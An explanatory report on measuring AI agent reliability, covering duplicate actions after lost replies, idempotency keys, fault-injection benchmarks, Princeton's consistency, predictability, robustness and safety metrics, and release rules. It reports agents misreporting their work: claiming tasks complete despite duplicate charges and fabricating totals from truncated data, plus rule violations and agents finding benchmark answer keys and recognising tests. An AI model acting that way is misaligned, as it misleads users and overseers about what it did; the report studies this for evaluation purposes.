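When a reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they first checked whether it had gone through. They repeated it in 56% of episodes when the request was still on its way, with rates of 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a user reading its report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

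These rates depend more on the tools than on the model. In LIMBO's standard version, most services don't accept idempotency keys. When Li changed that, agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being prompted, and duplicates across four models fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry. *FinalityBench* (2026) found the same pattern with hand-written payment procedures.

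Waiting longer before checking is a weaker remedy. It worked when every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds and the software waited two minutes. With delays of up to two hours, even a one-hour wait gave the right result in only 84% of episodes.

The scaffold can also cause duplicate actions without involving the model. Li tested a common setup in which software automatically retries timeouts and server errors up to three times. With these retries, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

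Tests should cover the limits of these keys. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a study of payment software, notes that services keep keys for a limited time, so a very late retry can still charge twice. The method in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time window. If the software recomputed the key after that window, the retry would look like a new payment.

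Software can prevent a second charge and still be unable to determine whether the first one went through, so an airline couldn't tell Ana whether she has paid. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software just after an action had taken effect. When the software used idempotency keys but didn't check the target system after restarting, it never repeated the action in 100 such crashes, but in all 100 it couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

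### What ReliabilityBench measured

Gupta combines repetition, rewording and faults in a *reliability surface*:

R(k, ε, λ) = average pass^k over all tasks, with requests reworded at strength ε and faults at level λ

At ε = 0.1, the software swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders conditions. At ε = 0.2, it adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. The ε values label the levels and don't measure how much the meaning changes. At λ = 0.2, about 17.5% of tool calls fail because of timeouts, rate limits, partial replies, changed interfaces or stale data.

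The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old by January 2026, in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also has the model reflect on its failures. The main experiment had 480 episodes per model, always with k = 2, and a comparison of fault types added 320, for 1,280 in total.

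Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. The episode counts imply 160 runs at each level, half of them with faults, so the number of successful runs fell from 155 to 141. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs, so two tasks that became unsolvable when reworded could explain the whole drop.

The comparison of fault types is even less certain. The success rate was 93.75% (75 of 80) with rate limits alone and 98.75% (79 of 80) with timeouts alone. Gupta concludes that agents handle timeouts well, but the published procedure returns the timeout message without running the tool. Retrying after a timeout was therefore always safe in this test and couldn't cause a double charge.

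### Wrong data without an error message

Studies with newer models find that agents have more trouble when a tool returns a plausible wrong answer than when it returns an error. ToolMaze has 400 tasks, each with a version for every type of fault. The tool may return an error message or a wrong value, either on the first call only or on every call. The table shows success rates for two of the nine models tested, with a standard prompt and with a warning that tools may fail.

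| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Error, first call only | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Error, every call | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong value, first call only | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong value, every call | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

An agent can easily fix a wrong value on the first call by calling the tool again, but only if it notices that the value is wrong. Kraishan separately measured how often agents notice problems, using smaller or older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms.

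The two studies got different results from prompting. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and this made no measurable difference. ToolMaze's warning helped, possibly because it also explained how to recover.

Partial data can lead an agent to confidently report a false result. In one run by Kaynar and colleagues, a truncated query returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct figure was $48,750. Across four agents, 38.3% of runs with partial replies ended in a fabricated answer like this one. When credentials were expired or missing, 13.2% of runs did, and agents more often admitted that they couldn't get the data.

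Ordinary code may prevent much of this. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checks, among other things, whether the figures in an answer appear in any tool result, and recalculates totals. Fabrication across all faults fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. But a program that recalculates a total from half the rows will get the same wrong total, so truncated data needs another check, such as comparing the number of rows with the expected count.

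### When the disturbance itself is flawed

Rewording a request can make it ambiguous. If Ana's request is reworded as "Can you push my flight back a day?", some people would take it to mean Thursday. An agent that asks which day she means, or picks the wrong one, isn't necessarily unreliable. Gupta doesn't describe checking whether the reworded requests kept their meaning, so some of the fall to 88.1% may come from requests that had become ambiguous.

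In ToolMaze, a language model writes each request from a planned sequence of tool calls. As a partial check, a second model reads only the request and reconstructs the sequence, and the researchers discard the task if the two sequences don't match. This catches a missing step but would probably not catch a changed date.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a change of wording should affect an agent's behavior. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave models a timeout, a valid idempotency key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". The rules in the prompt were the same, but "recovery key" sounds like a recommendation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the label carries meaning. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra retried safely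 in all 40 cases with either label. In LIMBO, two paraphrases of the system prompt gave duplicate rates of 21% and 22%, compared with 22% for the original. Sensitivity to wording seems to vary too much between models and prompts to be judged from one paraphrase test.

Injected faults may also differ from those in production. Iannillo and colleagues tried to make theirs realistic by classifying 57,240 discussions from public software projects and copying the mix of failures they found. With these faults, the average task-completion score of two open models fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. However, 91.3% of the reported failures were permanent, probably because people rarely report a fault that goes away by itself. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were transient or intermittent, so the test measures almost exclusively how agents cope with tools that stay broken. Some of the fall was surely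 unavoidable, since an agent can't finish a task if the only suitable tool never works. A company that logs its own tools' failures could inject faults at the rates in those logs instead.

In 12% of the runs with faults switched on, no fault occurred. Excluding these runs increases the average fall from 60% to 67%. In one of them, for example, the agent did a set of unit conversions from memory, without calling the tool, and scored 9.3.

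Summarizing the results as a ratio can favor a weaker agent. Princeton University's *Methodology* divides accuracy under a disturbance by accuracy without it and caps the ratio at 1. In ToolMaze, the open model Qwen3.5-397B succeeded on 42.0% of tasks without faults and 42.3% with an error on the first call, which gives it a score of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets 0.64, because it fell from 77.0% to 49.0%. Yet Claude completed more tasks with the fault than Qwen did. A weak agent has fewer successes to lose, and it may already fail the long tasks where a fault would do the most damage. Someone choosing between the two needs each agent's success rates with and without the fault, and preferably the number of tasks each agent completed without the fault but failed with it.

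## Measuring consistent behaviour, self-knowledge and severity of failure

Two agents can have the same pass@1 and pass^k but behave differently. Suppose each moves Ana's flight correctly in 16 of 20 runs. One takes the same steps every time, reports when something has gone wrong, and leaves the booking unchanged when it fails. The other takes different steps in every run, always reports success, and sometimes charges the wrong card.

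Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most complete attempt so far to measure such differences. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they score 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

The metrics fall into four dimensions that recur in industries where a failure can kill people.

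- *Consistency* means doing the same thing under the same conditions. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically.
- *Robustness* means coping when conditions get worse. Aircraft sensors have to work in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.
- *Predictability* means failing in ways that people can anticipate. The US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail.
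- *Safety* means limiting the harm when something does fail. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Repeated runs alone could never show that an agent's rate of catastrophic failure is as low as one in a billion per hour, because by the rule of three that would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe.

Engineers usually define reliability more narrowly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can apply this definition to agents yet, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will meet, or what its normal conditions are. They present their metrics as a practical substitute until researchers agree. An airline with one agent and a year of customer requests could probably answer all three questions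 for its own case, but its answers wouldn't help to compare models in general.

### How the Princeton tests work

Each agent attempts two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that people find fairly easy but that take several steps, such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. The agent's answer has to match the answer key. The second is the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after the Amazon audit of τ-bench's answer key.

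Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs of every task, at temperature zero where the model allows it. They then repeat the tasks under three kinds of disturbance:

- GPT-4o rewrites each request in five ways, imitating hurried users with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Software injects faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%.
- Software changes the format of the data and tools, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or switching from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock.

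After each run, the agent rates its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checks the trajectory for rule violations.

Like τ-bench, GAIA needed repairs. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, agents could find the correct answers in a file in their working directory and in online copies of the benchmark. File paths also contained the benchmark's name, so agents could tell that they were being tested. A missing software package made agents fail every question that came with an Excel file. The current results come from a scaffold without these faults.

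### The same result, the same steps and the same cost

*Outcome consistency* measures whether repeated runs of a task agree. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, then

C<sub>out</sub> = average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)<sup>2</sup>

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.36 on that task, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an outcome consistency of 0.84 for both Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024 that answers 12.9% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answers 79.2% correctly.

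The first version of the paper used a formula that gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five runs. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it.

The new formula still makes erratic agents look somewhat better than they are. An agent with an even chance of success on every run ought to score 0, but in five runs its observed share of successes can't be exactly half. With K runs per task and a true success rate of p, the expected score is

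(2p − 1)<sup>2</sup> + 4p(1 − p)/K

which for this agent is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

The three-run figure matters because the dashboard's current τ-bench results seem to come from three runs per task. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a success rate of 60.3%, which matches 47 successes in 78 runs (three runs of each of 26 tasks). No number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives that rate. With three runs, a task with mixed results always scores 0.11, so the published averages show how many tasks had mixed results. The table adds the figures from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

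| Model | Released | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 |

Success rates nearly quadrupled over these two years, while the number of unstable tasks fell by two. This fits the researchers' conclusion that consistency has hardly improved. But a difference of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance, so the test couldn't have detected a modest improvement.

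Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Some of the effect probably comes from the smaller models' low success rates, since an agent that nearly always fails is consistent by this measure.

*Trajectory consistency* compares the steps agents take. It has two versions, and Princeton University's description of the metrics limits both to successful runs because failed runs can differ for unrelated reasons.

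The distributional version compares how often each type of action occurs. For every pair of runs, it calculates the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 if the two runs use the same mix of actions and 1 if they have none in common. If one run consists of a lookup and a change, and another of a lookup and a cancellation, the divergence is 0.5. The score is 1 minus the average divergence.

The sequence version compares the order of the actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one. Suppose that in one run the agent reads the booking, reads the policy, searches for flights and changes the booking. In another run it reads the policy before the booking, then continues as before. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the distributional score is 1. Two of the four steps have to be replaced,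 so the sequence score is 0.5.

Agents scored higher on the mix of actions than on their order. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.79 for mix and 0.63 for order over both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a weakness in planning. However, part of the gap is built into the metrics, because two runs with the same order always have the same mix, but not vice versa.

*Resource consistency* covers things like cost, time and the number of calls. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, which gives the *coefficient of variation* (CV). Then

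C<sub>res</sub> = e<sup>−(average CV)</sup>

If costs typically vary by a quarter of their mean, the score is 0.78. GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, so its costs typically vary by about 17% and 49% of their mean. Costs also became less predictable on harder GAIA questions, where Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions.

The consistency dimension is the average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency, with the two trajectory scores first averaged into one.

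### Whether different steps do any harm

Rabanser and colleagues include trajectory consistency in the score because varied steps are harder to audit. They accept that varied steps can be useful, for instance when an agent has to work around an obstacle, and say that testers can leave the measure out. The order of steps can also matter to the customer, as when an agent charges a card before asking for permission, though she doesn't care whether it read her booking before or after the policy.

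*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a colleague's address and emailing her about a meeting. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 trajectories. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the models, which ran at a temperature of 1.

The models chose tools fairly consistently. The average similarity between two tool sequences, calculated like the Princeton sequence score, was 0.87. The *arguments*, the details the model fills in for each call, varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69. Yagubyan calculated this similarity by dividing the number of details two calls shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, two emails with the same recipient and subject but different text share two of four distinct details and score 0.5. The agents'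 final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

When two runs differed, they diverged within the first two steps in 60% of cases. Vague requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", lowered argument agreement from 0.72 to 0.52.

Stable tool sequences were associated with success. When tool similarity was 0.90 or higher, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Argument agreement was not significantly related to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless.

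Yagubyan's grading method makes this result less surprising. A run had to use certain tools to pass, so a run that skipped one was less similar to the others and also got a lower grade. The grader checked arguments only against loose patterns, such as the right recipient and a mention of "3pm", so an email could vary a lot and still pass. The study shows that different wording did no harm in these tasks, but not that agents can safely vary any argument.

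In medicine, a different argument in a tool call may mean a different dose. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, where an agent works with patient records and orders tests, medication and referrals. The study ran each model on every task five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs, and compared the orders the agents placed.

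At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28 tasks, the medical content of the orders changed, such as the dose or the substance to be measured. The agent sent some orders to an address where the real record server would have rejected them, but the benchmark reported them to the agent as successful.

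All five runs failed in 22 of the 43 tasks. The Princeton formula would give each of these tasks a perfect outcome consistency of 1, even though the agent did something different to the patient from run to run. Trajectory consistency wouldn't capture these differences either, because it covers only successful runs and compares types of action.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also note that the number of tasks in which orders ever differ can only go up as the tester adds runs. They therefore report the share of *pairs* of runs that disagree. If four runs place the same order and the fifth places a different one, four of the ten pairs disagree, which gives 0.4. Llama averaged 0.78 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.33 at 0.05. A study with three runs per task could compare its result with these figures.

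The models were far weaker than those a hospital could rent today, and the researchers don't expect the rates to hold elsewhere. They found no task in which an agent passed all five runs while changing what it ordered. In two tasks that agents always passed, only a label changed, such as "Orthopaedic" to "Orthopedic". The study is therefore consistent with Yagubyan's finding about successful runs, but it shows that an agent can fail in a new way each time, which matters if some failures are more dangerous than others.

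### Why faults looked easier than rewording

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate under disturbed conditions by its normal success rate, cap each ratio, and average the results. They found that agents handled tool faults and format changes well but had more trouble with reworded requests, a pattern they call counterintuitive. Across the 15 agents on the current dashboard, the average is about 0.97 for faults and 0.86 for rewording.

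The way the software injects faults may explain much of it. In the published procedure, 20% of calls trigger a fault, but the software then retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore meets a fault in only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, the chance of meeting even one is 19%. Every reworded run, by contrast, has a reworded request. Some agents in ToolMaze did much worse after a single error on the first call, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the Princeton scores that agents have mastered broken tools.

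Scores for rewording are higher on τ-bench than on GAIA. GPT-5.5 scores 1.00 on τ-bench and 0.91 on GAIA, and Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.83 and 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline task leaves the agent few sensible actions, however the customer phrases the request. On the open web, a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different search. The airline agent can also ask the customer to clarify, which probably helps.

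### Whether an agent knows that it has failed

An airline could check only the runs that the agent is unsure about, if the agent's confidence is a good predictor of success. The Princeton study measures how well confidence predicts success in three ways. In the formulas, c is the agent's confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

*Calibration* measures whether confidence matches the success rate. The tester sorts the runs into ten bins by confidence and compares the average confidence c̄<sub>b</sub> in each bin with the success rate ȳ<sub>b</sub>:

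P<sub>cal</sub> = 1 − Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) |ȳ<sub>b</sub> − c̄<sub>b</sub>|

where n<sub>b</sub> is the number of runs in the bin and N is the total.

*Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident after successes than after failures. The tester pairs every successful run with every failed one:

P<sub>AUROC</sub> = (pairs with higher confidence for the success + half of all ties) / all pairs

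Random guessing gives 0.5. The name comes from "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a standard measure that gives the same number.

The *Brier score* rewards both qualities:

P<sub>brier</sub> = 1 − average of (c − y)<sup>2</sup>

The table shows three invented agents that each succeed in eight of ten runs.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
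| Always 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 60% after a success, 50% after a failure | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 95% after a success, 30% after a failure | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The agent whose confidence is always 80% is perfectly calibrated, but the airline can't use that to tell which two bookings went wrong. The agent whose confidence is either 60% or 50% is badly calibrated and has the lowest Brier score, but the airline could find both failures by checking every run with a confidence below 55%.

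Calibration has improved a lot. On the airline tasks, it was 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination over the same three models rose from 0.41 to 0.57 and then 0.72, but other models did worse. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.52, so its confidence there is almost useless for finding failures. (It failed only about 15 of 78 runs, so this figure is quite uncertain.)

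Leaving out tasks with faulty answer keys also improved the scores. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists a success rate of 51.6%, calibration of 0.68 and discrimination of 0.62 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on all 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 67.7%, 0.81 and 0.75 for the 26 sound tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with the Brier score alone, which depends on accuracy even though they describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that always states its own average success rate p gets a Brier score of 1 − p(1 − p), even with no information about individual runs. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scores 0.844, compared with 0.837 for always stating its average. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.82, less than the roughly 0.84 it would get by always saying 81%. Predictability rose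 by 0.15 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but the score for stating the average would also have risen by about 0.08 because the success rate was higher. GPT-5.5's confidence is more informative on GAIA, where it scores 0.80, compared with 0.77 for stating the average.

An outside review on PREreview criticizes the preprint for relying on an agent's own statements, which can change with the phrasing of the question. The paper argues that ordinary users have no better option, because companies don't give them access to the internal probabilities of leading models, training a separate predictor requires labeled examples, and using a second model as judge adds cost and delay. That seems a good reason to measure what users can get. But the agent gives its rating only after it has finished, so a low rating can't stop it from changing Ana's booking, only prompt someone to check the booking afterward.

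### How bad the failures are

The safety dimension combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are. For the airline tasks, GPT-4o checks for violations such as changes the customer didn't request, wrong charges or refunds, missing identity checks, and exceptions granted under pressure. It is told not to count a refusal as a violation if the policy requires the refusal.

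*Compliance*, S<sub>comp</sub>, is the share of runs with no violation. For each run with a violation, the tester takes the most serious one and gives it a weight w of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). Then

S<sub>harm</sub> = 1 − average w over the runs with a violation

R<sub>saf</sub> = 1 − (1 − S<sub>comp</sub>)(1 − S<sub>harm</sub>)

The second formula subtracts the expected harm per run from 1. GPT-5.5 breaks a rule in 6.4% of its airline runs, and these violations have an average weight of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96.

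Newer models break rules far less often. Claude 3 Haiku broke rules in 64% of its runs and scored 0.55, while GPT-5.2 did so in 5% and scored 0.97. The tiny gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 amounts to about one run. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5's average severity of 0.6 is slightly above medium, but it comes from only about five runs.

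The weights also make violations look milder than the judge's labels do. The judge, GPT-4o, scores each error from 0 to 10. In its instructions, a score of 6 to 8 is "high", with exposed personal data as an example, but the formula gives these scores the medium weight of 0.5. Likewise, errors labelled medium in the instructions get the low weight.

The researchers acknowledge that an LLM judge can make errors and plan to check its verdicts against people's. PREreview adds that judging the harm done by an AI system is an unsolved problem. The judge used here is also much older than most of the models it assesses, so it may miss subtle violations by more capable agents, which would make recent models look safer than they are.

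Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes, and they want any decline in safety treated as a separate problem. But the safety score is itself an average, so it also hides rare catastrophes. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that deletes the customer database in 1% of runs. An airline would learn more from a count of severe violations, with a trajectory for each.

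Leaving safety out of the overall score also means that Claude 3 Haiku gets 0.70 for reliability in its airline runs, even though it broke a rule in almost two thirds of them.

### What the overall score measures

The overall score R is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. The table shows scores for five of the 15 agents on the November 2026 dashboard, averaged over both benchmarks.

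| Model | Success rate | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety (separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

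The study's main conclusion is that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The individual scores support this for consistency, where GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are level. The overall score is weaker evidence because it starts high. Claude 3 Haiku fails five tasks in six and still gets 0.69. The best agent, probably Claude Opus 4.5, gets 0.87, which closes more than half of the gap between Claude 3 Haiku and a perfect score. Whether that gain is small depends on what the scale means, and reliability scores have no common unit with success rates.

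Predictability, the dimension most closely tied to accuracy, accounts for about three quarters of the gap in overall score between the best and worst agents. The three dimensions are weighted equally, but predictability varies most across the 15 agents, from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency ranges from 0.69 to 0.84 and robustness from 0.84 to 0.99. The weights also affect the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both score 0.84, but GPT-5.5 would fall about 0.02 behind if consistency counted double.

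PREreview asks for guidance on choosing weights, because a bank would care more about rule violations than about stable costs. Rabanser and colleagues answer this kind of objection by advising users to set weights to suit their purpose and look at the individual metrics. A brainstorming tool, for example, shouldn't give the same ideas every time. This advice is sensible, and it makes the overall ranking much less useful than the twelve separate scores.

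The researchers reject the objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway, on the grounds that agents are still far from perfectly accurate. On GAIA, one agent has a success rate of 25.7% and a reliability score of 0.82, while GPT-5.5 has a success rate of 62.8% and a reliability score of 0.79. A less accurate agent can therefore have a higher reliability score, but few people would choose an agent that is wrong about three times out of four. The reliability score is useful mainly for comparing agents that succeed about equally often.

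GPT-5.5's reliability score also varies by benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page lists it as 0.89 on τ-bench, 0.10 above its GAIA score, and most of the difference comes from consistency (0.84 against 0.61). Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark and plan to add Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Scaffolds strongly affected model rankings in the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, so these additions could well change the order of the models.

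## Using reliability tests in development and release decisions

Whenever the airline changes its agent's model, instructions or tools, it has to decide whether to let the new version serve passengers. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams made such decisions without a fixed set of test tasks. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and *A/B tests*, in which some live customers get one version and the rest get another.

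### From the first failures to a regression suite

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, including the checks developers already do by hand and complaints in the support queue. A set this small is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Each task should be clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

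Some tasks should test whether the agent refrains from acting when it should. Anthropic's tests for Claude's web search included questions that Claude should answer from memory, because a test made up only of questions that need a search rewards an agent that searches for everything. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in customer service for the food delivery company Keeta. One training method in the paper produced an agent that immediately handed customers over to a human. It passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, but it would have scored very well on a test where a handover was always correct.

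Anthropic suggests keeping two sets of tasks. The *capability* set contains tasks that the agent mostly fails, which show developers where to improve it. The *regression* set contains tasks that the agent already handles, so its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means something has broken. Once the agent reliably passes a hard task, that task can move to the regression set, and the capability set then needs harder tasks. The code review company Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 until it replaced its single-attempt coding tests with longer ones.

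Software can run the regression set automatically, a practice programmers call *continuous integration*. A course by Anthropic recommends running the set on a schedule and after every change to the agent's configuration, and having someone review any change that lowers the pass rate before it takes effect. Changes to the scaffold need the same checks as changes to the model. On *AlphaEval* (2026), a set of 94 tasks from real companies, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in the Claude Code scaffold and 53.45 in the Codex scaffold.

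The course has the responsible team write a test for each failure in production and keep it permanently. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a cheap way to do this. Its software records an incident, then replays some parts of it, such as the model's replies, while running the rest with new code. In six simulated incidents, the resulting tests failed on the faulty code and passed once the code had a safeguard. If the model's reply is a recording, such a test can show that the software now blocks a bad action, but not that the model has stopped attempting it.

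A regression set also needs upkeep. If the airline raises its change fee from $60 to $75, an agent that charges the right amount will fail every old task written for the $60 fee. Jiang and colleagues generate their simulated cases from the latest company policy and then freeze them, so that all candidates are tested on the same cases. They also keep the failures they use for training separate from the cases they use for evaluation. Otherwise, a better score might only mean that the model had learned those particular cases.

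New tasks can make a better agent look worse. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed more than 20 internal releases of one system while its test grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, and the success rate fell as the test got harder. A team should therefore compare the old and new versions on the same tasks.

### A release rule with numbers

Suppose the airline's regression set has 100 tasks, and it runs each one ten times. Before testing a new version, it sets four limits.

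| What the airline counts | Limit |
|---|---|
| Failed runs | At most 2% (20 of 1,000) |
| pass^10 | At least 90% (90 tasks pass all ten runs) |
| Failures on any one task | Three or more in ten runs block the release |
| Severe violations, such as changing a stranger's booking | None in 3,000 runs on a separate, varied set of tasks |

The first two limits catch different problems. If 20 failures are spread across 20 tasks, the failure rate is barely acceptable, but pass^10 is only 80%. If all 20 come from two tasks, pass^10 is 98%, and only the limit on single tasks blocks the release.

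By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs suggest a rate of severe violations below 0.1%, provided the runs are independent. At that rate, an airline that handles 10,000 changes a day could still have up to ten severe violations a day, so it also needs protection outside the agent, such as a booking system that rejects changes to other customers' bookings.

If a regression task that the old version passed ten times out of ten fails once with the new version, that is weak evidence that the agent has got worse. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each run will fail at least one of ten runs on 9.6% of tasks, or about ten tasks in this set.

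The airline should first read the trajectory. If the agent committed a severe violation, the airline stops the release. If the simulated user or a tool caused the failure, the airline repairs the test and repeats it with both versions. Otherwise, it runs the task 30 more times and holds the release if more than one of those runs fails. An agent with a true success rate of 99% on this task passes this check 96% of the time, one with 90% passes 18% of the time, and one with 80% passes 1% of the time. The first failure still counts towards the overall limits.

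To meet the limits reliably, an agent also has to perform better than they require. An agent that succeeds in exactly 99% of runs on every task would miss the pass^10 limit by chance in more than a third of tests. At 99.5%, the agent would nearly always meet the limit.

### Autonomy and errors that cannot be undone

The 2% limit would be too strict for an agent that only drafts replies and too lax for one that deletes databases. The acceptable failure rate depends on what a failure costs. Suppose each change the agent handles saves the airline $5 in staff time, and a failure costs c dollars. The agent saves money as long as its failure rate f satisfies

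f < 5 / c

If staff can fix a typical mistake for $50, the airline breaks even at a failure rate of 10%. If the agent gives up the last seat on a full flight and fixing the mistake costs $500, the break-even rate falls to 1%.

Human approval raises the failure rate that the airline can tolerate. If an employee checks each change for $2 and catches nine out of ten mistakes, the airline saves only $3 per change, but a failure costs it $50 on average instead of $500, so the limit rises to 6%. This calculation leaves out harm that the airline doesn't pay for, such as a passenger missing a funeral, which is one reason for a separate limit on severe violations.

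METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, notes that some tasks, where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to detect, need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating.

### Why a 27-hour time horizon does not mean 27 hours unattended

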